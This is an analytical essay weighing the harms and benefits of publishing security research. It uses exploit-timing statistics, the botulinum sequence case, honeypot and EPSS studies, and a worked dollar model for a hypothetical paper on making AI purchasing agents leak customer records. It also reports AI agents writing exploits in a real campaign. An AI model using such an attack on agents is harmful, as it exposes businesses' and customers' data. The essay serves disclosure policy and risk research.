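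| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Google, mean | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7, median | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| Rapid7, mean | 61 days (2024) | 28.5 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck, median | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock, average | One week (2025) | One day (2026) |

Every measure has fallen, as one would expect from Anand's argument. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, according to Rapid7's newest figure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

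Much of the disagreement comes from which flaws each company counts. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), about 39% had evidence of exploitation before publication or within 31 days after it, but 30% had none until more than a year later. An average delay calculated only from recent flaws is much shorter because such long delays have not had time to occur.

The negative averages are weak evidence for the 30-minute claim. Attackers who use a flaw before its patch exists cannot have learned it from the patch, so a mean of −7 days reflects how often attackers find flaws first. Such early discovery is easily confused with fast exploitation after disclosure, as with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the PHP programming language. Symantec's Dick O'Brien cited exploitation attempts 19 minutes after disclosure as a sign of how fast attackers now move, but Amazon had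 detected an attempt four days before disclosure. In VulnCheck's data, 61% of the flaws exploited within a month of publication had been exploited by publication day.

Counts of attacks are more useful here, but they conflict. Garrity found that about 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of flaws published had risen by 45% in six months. Google's analysts, however, recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and believe most of the increase came from flaws that were already public. Subtracting their monthly averages for attacks on undisclosed flaws leaves roughly 2.6 already-public flaws exploited per month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. The analysts think it possible that AI tools made patches and announcements easier to exploit, but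 their figures can't separate that from other causes. Google's count is also much smaller than VulnCheck's, so some of the rise could come from a change in what its analysts happened to see.

The closest match to Anand's test is an attack investigated by the security company GreyNoise and described in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z. One operator used a few hundred AI agents to write exploits for two flaws in print-management software, four days after the flaws became public. The agents went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours, and the campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations. This is much stronger evidence that cheap models can speed up real attacks than a laboratory test is. It also suggests that writing the exploit took only a small part of the time between disclosure and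 attack.

All of these averages cover only exploited flaws. Google's analysts observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. An author whose attack works remotely on widely used software should probably assume that attacks could begin within days of a patch, but for a typical flaw, nobody may ever detect an attack.

### How quickly defenders can respond

Verizon's announcement of its 2026 report, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, claimed that AI was shrinking the time for defence "from months to mere hours". The same report found that the median time to patch an exploited flaw had risen from 32 days to 43, and that the median number of such flaws an organisation had to patch had risen from 11 to 16. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a median patching time of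 87 days.

When patching takes this long, faster exploit writing adds relatively little to attackers' total opportunity. If attacks start five days after the patch and organisations install it at Verizon's pace, about 92% of targets are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. If AI let attackers start within half an hour of the patch, their total opportunity would rise by about 8%. If organisations patched twice as fast, it would fall by more than half.

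AI can help with the earlier stages. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, one contributor wrote that anyone who publishes a flaw should at least use their AI to supply a possible patch. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, agreed. Anand recommends that companies use language models to analyse new patches, scan the outside code they depend on and check that a fix works. Someone still has to review a model's patch, and a wrong one creates more work for the maintainer.

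Installation is harder to automate, because an organisation may have to test an update and interrupt its business to apply it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now recommends patching the riskiest flaws within as little as three days, much faster than the patching Verizon and Moody's measured. O'Brien advises relying less on patches. Limiting what each program and AI agent can do, and inspecting data before it leaves a device, can reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. Symantec sells security products, which gives O'Brien an interest in that conclusion, but limiting the purchasing agents' access to records would work in the same way.

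Garrity expects access to better models to help defenders more than attackers for now, because defenders can find and fix flaws first. His figures show that much work remains after a flaw is found. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Claude, but he could trace only 126 of them to published entries in the public register of flaws. Many of the others may be awaiting confirmation or a patch, or may never need an entry.

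### The botulinum toxin sequence

A publication delay can last until a defence exists rather than for a fixed number of days. In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers from the California Department of Public Health on a new form of botulinum toxin. The researchers had reported that available antitoxins did not neutralise it. According to Branswell in *A Botulism Bind*, the researchers left out the toxin's gene sequence with the editors' agreement, and the journal planned to add it once an antitoxin had been developed.

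Several journal editors supported the decision. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) argued that the restriction need only be temporary, because an antitoxin was likely to be feasible fairly soon. They also noted that nobody had settled which scientists could see the sequence in the meantime, or whether the restriction would ever expire.

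The first of those gaps mattered most. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the California team for the bacterial strain in 2011 to test existing treatments, but did not receive it until January 2014. Korch (2014), writing on behalf of the US health department in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, said the department had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor set conditions on publication.

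NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that once CDC scientists had the strain, they found that the antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked. Food and Drug Administration scientists, who knew of the CDC's preliminary results, published the sequence in December 2014, according to CIDRAP. The CDC published its full results in June 2015.

The sequence stayed unpublished until scientists had reason to think a treatment worked, but the wait was longer than it needed to be. The CDC had its preliminary answer within 11 months of receiving the strain. If the strain had arrived at the end of 2011, the CDC might have finished the same work almost a year before the California papers appeared. The case doesn't show that the delay prevented any misuse, since nobody knows whether anyone wanted the sequence or could have used it.

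Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the journal for issuing the warning without the dangerous details, but criticised it for withholding the sequence entirely from other researchers. In a commentary that CIDRAP summarised, he argued that vetted teams could have received it in confidence, and that an independent party or an expiry date could keep anyone from using secrecy against competitors. One of the journal's reviewers had proposed waiting a year or two for countermeasures and then publishing everything, because a paper without the sequence offered little to medicine or defence.

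The purchasing-agent paper could set a similar condition. The researcher would give all three vendors the complete attack at once and publish when an independent tester confirms that it no longer works. She would also need a final date in case a vendor never responds. If the weakness is common to many models, a complete fix may never come, and she would have to decide in advance how much protection is enough.

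## What happened after attack details were released

Researchers have released details of thousands of software attacks, and sensors around the world have recorded many of the attacks that followed. Researchers can test an estimate of uplift against these records, which show what attackers did. The records are easy to misread, though, because an attack that follows a publication might have happened without it.

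### Attacks that follow publication and attacks it causes

Attackers and researchers tend to pick the same flaws. A flaw that lets a stranger take over widely used software is valuable to a criminal and brings a researcher more attention than a minor fault in an obscure program. So any difference in attacks between flaws with and without published exploit code partly reflects how attractive the flaws already were, as well as any effect of publication.

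The table uses 1,000 invented flaws to show how misleading this can be. Researchers publish code for half of the attractive flaws and for a few of the others. Attackers exploit 30% of the attractive flaws and 2% of the others, without ever looking at the published code.

| Type of flaw | With code | Of these, exploited | Without code | Of these, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 attractive | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
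| 800 unattractive | 50 | 1 | 750 | 15 |
| All 1,000 | 150 | 31 (21%) | 850 | 45 (5%) |

Attackers exploit the flaws with published attack code about four times as often as those without it, even though the code helped nobody. The flaws' attractiveness is a confounder, meaning it affects both the supposed cause (publishing the code) and the supposed effect (exploitation).

*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws. Code was much more likely to exist for some types of weakness than for others, and slightly more likely for flaws with higher severity scores. The code typically appeared within two days of the flaw's publication, which makes it hard to separate the effect of releasing code from the effect of announcing the flaw.

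Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it. InfoQ's *The Attacker Defender Divide* (2021) describes an analysis in which this happened with about a quarter of exploited flaws. Defenders who catch such an attack may study the attacker's code and publish a version of it. The flaw would then appear in the records with both public code and heavy exploitation, even though the exploitation led to the publication.

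### Kenna and Cyentia's 60,000 flaws

A study of nearly 60,000 flaws tried to settle whether releasing exploit code helps attackers or defenders. Kenna Security, a company that helps organisations decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied the data. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, did the analysis and wrote it up as Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*. Kenna's press release, which OurCrowd (2021) reposted, is dated May 13, 2021. (The file's present web address contains the year 2026, but that is not when it came out.)

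The analysts looked at 59,695 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. They had scans of 13 million computers and other devices at nearly 500 organisations, and records of attacks from the security company Fortinet and other sources. They counted anything from a demonstration to a working attack as exploit code. Such code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, and 3.7% had recorded attacks, but only 1.3% had both. So about 20% of the flaws with public code had recorded attacks, compared with 2.6% of those without.

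In the study, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier (median 90) when exploit code was released before the patch than when the patch came first. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity as the rest, spread over six times as many organisations.

The 98-day figure depends on how long the analysts collected data. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020), which analysed 473 exploited flaws, had put the shift at 47 days. The two groups' curves move further apart over time, so a longer study gives a larger average.

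A bigger problem is that the analysts measured exploitation from the day of the patch, so the figure also depends on when the vendor released it. Suppose researchers disclose two flaws on the same day, exploit code for both appears on day 30, and attacks on both begin on day 100. One vendor releases a patch on day 10 and the other on day 60. Measured from the patch, attacks on the first flaw began after 90 days and attacks on the second after 40. The second flaw, whose exploit code preceded its patch, seems to have been attacked 50 days sooner only because its patch came later. Some of the 98 days could have arisen this way.

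### Three hypotheses, and a fourth

The first of Cyentia's three hypotheses about early exploit code was that it helps defenders by getting flaws fixed sooner. The analysts rejected it because, in the first year after disclosure, organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code preceded the patch, compared with 53 days for other flaws. But organisations can't install a patch before it exists, so a longer wait for the vendor could explain the whole ten-day difference. Cyentia also used the comparison to dismiss the argument that early code leads vendors to release patches sooner, but the comparison doesn't measure how fast vendors work.

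Other research suggests that early disclosure does lead vendors to release patches sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang reached this conclusion in 2005, according to *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). That finding concerns disclosure in general, which may be enough to speed up a vendor's response without any exploit code.

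The second hypothesis was that early code only makes attacks easier to notice. Security products recognise many attacks by a signature, a pattern that matches the attack's traffic or files, and public code might help companies write signatures sooner. The analysts found that signatures instead took longer to appear when code preceded the patch. This is good evidence against the hypothesis, since late signatures should delay the first recorded attack. The analysts were less convincing when they played down the finding that, for 17% of flaws, sensors picked up an attack on the first day they had a signature. This suggests that some of those attacks were already under way.

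Cyentia rejected these two hypotheses and accepted the third, that early code helps attackers. The summary claims that the analysts "ruled out all other hypotheses that might explain this shift", but they ruled out only two. They did not rule out the obvious rival, that people publish early code for the flaws attackers wanted anyway, and they did not test whether attacks had prompted the code. Elsewhere in the report, the analysts say that they don't claim to have proved the hypothesis and that the link between code and attacks is "fairly loose" across software vendors, though Kenna's press release called the result a definitive answer.

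Attackers can exploit some kinds of flaw without special code, so the analysts repeated the activity comparison using only flaws that allow remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's machine. The ratio rose from nearly 15 to nearly 30, so the mix of flaw types is unlikely to explain the original ratio. But these flaws still differ in how many organisations run the affected software and how hard the attack is, and either difference could attract both researchers and criminals.

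A ratio of averages is also unstable when a few flaws account for most of the attacks. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws ever reached more than one organisation in ten. If a handful of famous flaws all have public code, they alone can produce most of a 15-fold difference.

Exploit code probably helps attackers, since people build it into hacking tools. But Cyentia's 15 doesn't confirm the almost ninefold increase from a finished tool in the purchasing-agent example, because nobody knows how much of the 15 would remain if flaws with and without exploit code were otherwise equally attractive to attackers.

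A stronger study would match flaws of the same type and severity in the same product. It would be even stronger if it used releases whose timing had nothing to do with attackers, such as those set by a conference date fixed months earlier. A jump in attacks right after such a date would be hard to explain without the release.

Kenna had an interest in the outcome, since companies like it use exploit code as one of the signs for ranking flaws for their customers. Cyentia recommended leaving more time between the patch and the release of the code, and praised Google's Project Zero for adding 30 days. This advice is sounder than the causal claim. Organisations were slow to install patches whichever way the code came out, so the extra time protects some of them even if code helps attackers only a little.

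### Full disclosure against limited disclosure

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure of security flaws, where the finder tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, where vendors or security companies hear first. Mitra and Ransbotham used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's class summary of the paper, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers combined them with details of each flaw from a national database.

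After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both forms of disclosure. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began sooner and ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure.

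Ransbotham and Mitra interpret the early end of the attacks as a sign that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures (*Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, LSE Business Review, 2016). They argue that attackers drop a technique when it stops working, so an earlier end suggests earlier protection. That is plausible, but it is an inference from what attackers did. Attacks may also end earlier because attackers who start sooner run out of easy targets sooner, or leave for a newer flaw.

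The same number of attacks can cause different amounts of harm. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts in both cases. Under limited disclosure, the average attempt comes when 40% of targets are still vulnerable, so 400 succeed. Under full disclosure, the attempts come earlier, when perhaps 60% are vulnerable, so 600 succeed. Faster countermeasures under full disclosure would narrow the gap and could reverse it. Alerts record attempts, whether or not they succeed, so they can't show which kind of disclosure led to more successful attacks.

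The study suggests that publishing a flaw without warning leads to earlier attacks than telling the vendor first. It has no group of flaws that stayed secret, so an author can't use it to estimate how many attacks would have happened without any disclosure.

Full disclosure made more difference in periods when researchers were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest attackers may concentrate on times when defenders are overstretched. If so, the large number of flaws that AI tools now find would make full disclosure more harmful than it was in 2007. On the other hand, many more systems now update themselves.

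### The same flaw before and after

Another way to account for some flaws being more attractive to attackers is to compare attacks on the same flaw before and after its disclosure. The flaw's type and the software's popularity change little in the week of disclosure, so they don't explain a sudden change in attacks.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied zero-day flaws, which attackers use before the public knows about them. They started with known flaws and looked up the malicious files that exploited them. Then they searched Symantec's records of what 11 million computers had downloaded to see when those files first appeared. They looked only at Windows and software written for it, and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days.

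Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of new malicious files exploiting the flaws rose by 183 to 85,000 a day, depending on the flaw. So an attack can be in use while prior availability (p) is close to zero, because a few people are keeping it to themselves. An author who learns that somebody already uses her attack may therefore overestimate p.

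The rise in files overstates the rise in attacks. Disclosure lets antivirus companies write signatures, and attackers respond by repackaging the same attack in new files to evade those signatures. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain such a large increase, and they are probably right about the largest figures. But they had no comparison group, and defenders often discover a secret attack because it has started to spread, so some of the growth might have happened without disclosure.

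Arora and colleagues did have a comparison group. They used 14 honeypots, computers connected to the internet only so that researchers can watch people attack them. No one has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are easy to tell from normal traffic. They counted attacks on 328 flaws over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret at the time, some were public without a patch, and the rest had patches.

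Arora and colleagues concluded that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. They looked at how attacks on published flaws changed from one period to the next, and subtracted the change for flaws that remained secret. They used this method because many of the patched flaws were years old and attackers had lost interest in them, which made publication look protective in a simple comparison. Attackers targeted 28% of the secret flaws, 22% of those published without a patch and 9% of the patched ones.

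That figure is wrong because the table behind it contains a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the table lists this as an increase of 1.96. Recalculating from the table's averages gives about 0.27. Almost all of that comes from the first period, when secret flaws averaged 2.38 attacks a day with a standard error of 2.22, almost as large as the average. Without that period, the effect of publication is slightly negative, at about −0.06.

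A regression that compared each flaw with itself over time gave an increase of 0.11 attacks a day on publication, and another 0.17 once there was a patch. In a version that also allowed for the time since each event, patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. Attackers had targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so it isn't surprising that the estimates depend on the method. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch came out with the announcement, and 40 days after when it didn't. This fits later experience, and is what one would expect if attackers were already learning from patches 20 years before AI could help them.

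The honeypot study also missed flaws that attackers found and kept secret for good, which matters for p. The researchers drew their sample from a public register, so a flaw counted as secret only if somebody later published it.

Together, the studies make it likely that disclosure leads to earlier attacks and spreads a technique beyond its first users, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much it multiplies the total harm.

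### Turning published code into a probability

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses similar records to estimate the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days, so that defenders know what to patch first. A forecast can use any signal that tends to accompany attacks, whether or not the signal causes them, so confounding matters much less for EPSS than for an author deciding whether to publish.

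*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts working through FIRST, an international forum for security response teams, built the system in stages. The first version predicted attacks over the first year by putting 16 facts about a flaw into a formula that fitted in a spreadsheet. The third version used 1,477 facts, including whether exploit code is on any of three public sites, whether security-testing tools cover the flaw, how often people mention it on Twitter, who makes the software, and how old and severe the flaw is.

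The developers then matched these facts with records of attempted attacks. Sensors from four organisations recorded daily which flaws attackers tried to use, and between July 2016 and December 2022 they detected attempts on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws. The developers used this history to train a model made of many decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The system updates its scores every day, so a flaw's score can jump when somebody releases code to exploit it.

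FIRST released a fourth version in March 2025, but the published tests described here cover earlier versions. According to Cyentia's *Visual Exploration*, defenders who fixed every flaw with a version 3 score of at least 10% would have fixed 80% of the flaws attackers went on to use, and about half of their fixes would have been for flaws attackers used. That is a good result for ranking flaws, but it doesn't show that the scores are calibrated, which would require attackers to use about 10% of the flaws scored at 10%, 40% of those scored at 40%, and so on.

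Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, judged EPSS less favourably. She checked the version 3 scores of 250 flaws just before the US government added them to its catalogue of exploited flaws. More than two-thirds scored below 36%, a threshold Jacobs and colleagues had used to decide what to fix.

Her result could occur even if the scores were perfectly accurate, because she looked only at flaws that attackers had used. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 2% chance of exploitation, another 100 each have a 50% chance, and the system scores all of them correctly. Attackers would use about 200 of the first group and 50 of the second, so about 80% of the exploited flaws would have scored 2%. Testing the scores would also require knowing how many low-scoring flaws attackers did not use.

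Parla found that, among the most severe flaws, nearly all those from 2022 or earlier had high scores before the government listed them, but 42 of 57 newer ones had consistently low scores. Attacks are easier to predict when attackers have used a flaw for years, and Cyentia found that 38% of current attempts target flaws more than ten years old. But an author cares about a new attack, for which the system has the least data.

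Parla also describes a case that shows why a score can't be read as the effect of publishing. Log4Shell was a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. Its score in an earlier version of EPSS fell by more than 30 points when a ready-made attack for it disappeared from Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing security. The score recovered when the code returned about 25 days later. Attacks stayed frequent throughout, and people were posting new variants of the code on GitHub. Withdrawing the code from Metasploit had apparently prevented very little misuse, despite the large drop in the score.

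The purchasing-agent researcher couldn't get a score anyway. Since its second version, the system has covered only published flaws, so it can't help someone who is still deciding whether to publish. The flaw must also be listed in the public register, and flaws in hosted AI services often aren't.

### Designer drugs and borrowed tools

Statistics on software flaws can't show which publication a particular attacker used. In a few cases other evidence does show this, and the clearest of these cases come from chemistry.

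In the 1990s, David Nichols, a chemist at Purdue University, studied how a compound called MTA affected rats' brains. Other people then made it into tablets and sold them. In a 2011 essay in Nature, Nichols wrote that by 2002 six deaths had been associated with the drug, some involving other drugs or very large doses. He had also learned from the Wall Street Journal that a European seller of "legal highs" was searching scientific papers for new products and had found his especially valuable.

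John W. Huffman of Clemson University made hundreds of compounds to study how cannabis acts on the body. In 2008 German laboratories found one of them, JWH-018 (named with his initials), in a herbal smoking mixture sold as Spice.

The link from paper to product is unusually strong in these cases. Manufacturers were unlikely to arrive at the same molecule by chance, and one of them said he got his ideas from published research. This shows that they used the research, but not how much extra harm it caused, which is the uplift. Sellers of legal highs switched to other compounds when governments banned the first ones, and the literature described many alternatives. If Huffman had published nothing, they might have sold something else, which could have been safer or more dangerous.

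Open-source attack tools leave similar traces. Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011 to show that Windows kept passwords where an intruder could recover them. Six years later, the NotPetya attack, which did enormous damage to companies around the world, used code derived from it. The attackers were skilled and could probably have written an equivalent, so the tool may mainly have saved them time. Criminals who couldn't have written such a tool themselves gained much more from it.

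Sometimes criminals create the tool themselves. Mirai took over internet-connected devices in 2016, and others made their own versions after its source code became public, according to SecurityWeek. These versions show that releasing code lets new groups take part, but not how much total harm increased, because the groups may have been competing for the same devices. Arora and colleagues note that attackers in general have less to gain from a computer that somebody else already controls.

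Attacks on AI systems are harder to trace, because an attacker can reword a prompt until none of the original text remains. Apparent criminal use of a new idea can also turn out to be the research itself. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program was a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded to a public malware-scanning site during testing.

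A better test would adapt the honeypot study. Before publishing the purchasing-agent paper, the researcher could put several decoy agents online with invented customer records and log every attempt to extract them. She would count the attempts that used her technique before and after publication, and do the same for another technique that nobody had published. Exact copies of the paper's wording would give a lower limit on the number of attackers who had read it. The decoys would miss anyone who chose targets carefully, and she would need to make sure they didn't reveal the attack before the paper came out.

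### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Nichols, Huffman and Delpy are well known because people misused their work. Such cases prove that published research gets misused and show how it happened, but they can't show how often, because a list of them leaves out the chemists whose compounds nobody sold. A list of 20 papers that led to misuse would look the same whether they came from 10,000 papers or 40.

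Known cases may also be unrepresentative. Toxicologists look into a drug that kills its users, and investigators look into an attack that shuts down shipping companies, but a small fraud based on a published trick may never be traced to the publication. A list of famous cases therefore probably overstates the average harm per misused paper and understates how many papers are misused.

Choosing cases because nothing happened has the opposite effect and makes the risk look too low. The lack of serious misuse after the release of GPT-2, often cited as an example of needless alarm, is compatible with a high risk. If a release had a 30% chance of leading to serious misuse, there would still be none 70% of the time.

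To estimate a rate of misuse, someone has to list the publications first and then follow all of them, as Householder and colleagues did with software flaws. A conference could list attack papers on AI as it accepts them, then look for signs of misuse after one, five and ten years. The ten-year check is necessary because misuse can appear late. Huffman's compound was in print by 1998, and the first two checks would have found no misuse of it.

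## A worked estimate for one paper

We can now combine the four factors into a dollar estimate for the purchasing-agent paper. Every input below is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Rates are per month, and the values replace those in earlier examples.

### The cost of a month of attacks

Let B be the monthly loss if every relevant attacker had the technique and every target were still vulnerable:

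B = attempts per month × S × loss per success

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from much the same parts. They multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. To get the chance of success, they split an attack into steps and multiplied the chances of completing each step after completing the one before.

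For the purchasing-agent attack, suppose half of attempts get past the identity checks for a supplier account, 40% of those make an agent leak records, and half of those lead to a sale. S is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. With 200 attempts a month and a loss of $5,000 per success, B is $100,000 a month. This assumes the number of attempts stays steady, a simplification Clymer and colleagues also make in their uplift model.

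### From monthly loss to uplift

By the earlier formulas, (1 − p)e^(−rt) of attackers would still lack the technique after t months without the paper, and e^(−mt) of targets would still be open. If uptake is full, the paper gives everyone the technique on publication day, so at time t it adds losses at a monthly rate of

B × (1 − p)e^(−rt) × e^(−mt)

Adding this up over all future months (integrating from zero to infinity) gives the gross uplift:

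U = B(1 − p) / (r + m)

Here 1 − p is the share of attackers who learn something from the paper. The paper helps them for an average of 1/(r + m) months, because the help ends when the attacker would have found the technique anyway or when someone protects the target. Multiplying by B converts the result to dollars.

With p = 0.3, r = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the uplift is 0.7/0.15 = 4.67 months' worth of attacks. This amounts to about 93 extra successful attacks and about $467,000 in losses, 83% of which fall in the first year.

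An r of 0.1 a month means about 70% of the attackers who lack the technique would find it within a year, which is much faster than the 2017 studies of software flaws suggest. With r at 0.01, close to the rate for Chrome in those studies, the uplift rises to about $1.17 million.

If only a share u of those attackers learn from the paper, the gross uplift is multiplied by u. At an uptake of 40%, it falls from $467,000 to $187,000.

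### When publication speeds up the repair

Suppose publication changes the mitigation rate from m₀ to m₁. With the paper, every attacker has the technique and the total loss is B/m₁. Without it, the total is B/m₀ minus B(1 − p)/(r + m₀), the damage attackers cannot do while they lack the technique. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the net uplift:

U = B[1/m₁ − 1/m₀ + (1 − p)/(r + m₀)]

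The first two terms are the average number of months a target stays open with the paper and without it. If publication speeds up the repair, their difference is negative. The last term, the help to attackers, comes from the earlier formula.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a flaw into the time defenders take to discover it and the time they take to patch it. An m₀ of 0.05 means targets stay open for an average of 20 months. If the vendors take 15 of those months to notice the flaw, and publication removes that wait, targets stay open for five months and m₁ is 0.2. The table shows how this changes the result.

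| r | m₁ | Loss with paper | Loss without paper | Net uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 (no change) | $2.00 million | $1.53 million | $467,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | $500,000 | $1.53 million | −$1.03 million |
| 0.01 | 0.05 (no change) | $2.00 million | $833,000 | $1.17 million |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | $500,000 | $833,000 | −$333,000 |

The break-even point, where the paper neither adds to misuse nor reduces it, is

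m₁ = m₀(r + m₀) / (r + pm₀)

At an r of 0.1, break-even is near 0.065, so publication has to cut the average time a target stays open from 20 months to about 15. At an r of 0.01, break-even is 0.12, so publication has to cut that time to about eight months. The cut has to be larger because withholding the paper does less harm when attackers are slow to find the technique.

Partial uptake now has a second effect, because attackers who don't learn from the paper may still find the technique later, when more targets are protected. Subtracting B(1 − p)(1 − u)/(r + m₁) from the net uplift accounts for this. Net uplift is therefore lowest when vendors read the paper and attackers don't. With an m₁ of 0.2 and an uptake of 40%, the result falls from −$1.03 million to −$1.17 million.

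Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made a similar comparison for software flaws. He argued that disclosure reduces the cost of attacks only if

p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

C_pub is the cost of attacks after a flaw becomes public, and C_priv is the cost while a few attackers use it secretly. The term p_r is the chance that attackers find the flaw if its discoverer stays silent, which is different from the p used here. He used the ages of about 1,400 flaws when they came to light to estimate that a flaw takes an average of 48.6 months to be found, a rate of about 0.02 a month. He found little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile, even with assumptions he chose to favour it, such as that only attackers rediscover flaws.

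Rescorla also advised researchers to assume they were the first to find a flaw unless they had evidence that someone else knew it, which amounts to setting p at zero. With r at 0.02 and m₀ still at 0.05, publication would have to make repair 3.5 times faster to break even, compared with 1.3 times in the main example.

### Novices, programmers and specialists

The single estimate treats all attackers alike. The next table divides the same 200 attempts and $100,000 among three groups. The average p stays at 0.3, the average r stays close to 0.1, and the mitigation rate stays at 0.05.

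| Group | Attempts per month | S | B | p | r | Gross uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 150 | 0.02 | $15,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | $225,000 |
| Programmers | 40 | 0.25 | $50,000 | 0.15 | 0.05 | $425,000 |
| Specialists | 10 | 0.70 | $35,000 | 0.60 | 0.35 | $35,000 |
| All | 200 | 0.10 | $100,000 | 0.30 | about 0.1 | $685,000 |

The total is 47% higher than the $467,000 from the single estimate, although the averages are almost the same. Specialists raise the average r but gain little from the paper. Novices and programmers would have waited much longer to find the technique, and the single estimate understates that wait. If the groups are expected to differ, it is therefore better to estimate each one separately and add the results. The break-even m₁ also rises, from 0.065 to 0.076.

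The formula assumes that S is the same whether or not the author publishes, which is wrong if she releases a finished tool. Suppose the tool raises the novices' S from 0.02 to 0.6 and they still make 150 attempts a month. They would cause $9 million in total losses with the tool and $75,000 without any publication, so their part of the uplift would rise from $225,000 to about $8.9 million.

### Letting the inputs vary

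One could honestly defend a wide range of values for each input. The next table varies one input at a time, again with a single group and an unchanged mitigation rate.

| Input | Range | Uplift at low end | Uplift at high end | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $10,000 to $1 million | $46,700 | $4.67 million | 100 |
| r | 0.02 to 0.5 | $1.0 million | $127,000 | 7.9 |
| p | 0.1 to 0.8 | $600,000 | $133,000 | 4.5 |
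| m | 0.02 to 0.3 | $583,000 | $175,000 | 3.3 |

Varying B, r, m and p together gives estimates from $2,500 to $22.5 million, a 9,000-fold difference. Murray and colleagues split a change in a product among its factors in proportion to the logarithm of the change in each. By that measure, B accounts for about half of the difference, r and m together for a third, and p for a sixth. Narrowing B to a tenfold range would reduce the difference to 900-fold, while knowing p exactly would reduce it only to 2,000-fold.

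The wide range for B is realistic. The cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities.

As before, r matters less when repair is fast. Moving r across its range changes the uplift 13-fold if m is 0.02, but only 2.5-fold if m is 0.3.

The two extremes occur only if all four inputs are at their limits at once. Murray and colleagues estimated how likely different totals were with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times. Suppose the four inputs are independent, p is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, and the others are equally likely to be anywhere in theirs on a logarithmic scale. About 90% of estimates would fall between roughly $20,000 and $3 million. That is still a 150-fold range, and Murray and colleagues advise against using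 the exact numbers from their models for decisions.

### Choices that survive the range

B, the least certain input, multiplies harm and benefit equally, so it doesn't affect whether net uplift is positive or negative. An author deciding between publication and silence can therefore ignore it and ask how much publication would speed up repair. Across the whole range, the speed-up needed to break even runs from 1% to 6.4-fold, and it never exceeds 1/p. If p is 0.3, a 3.4-fold speed-up is enough whatever the value of r.

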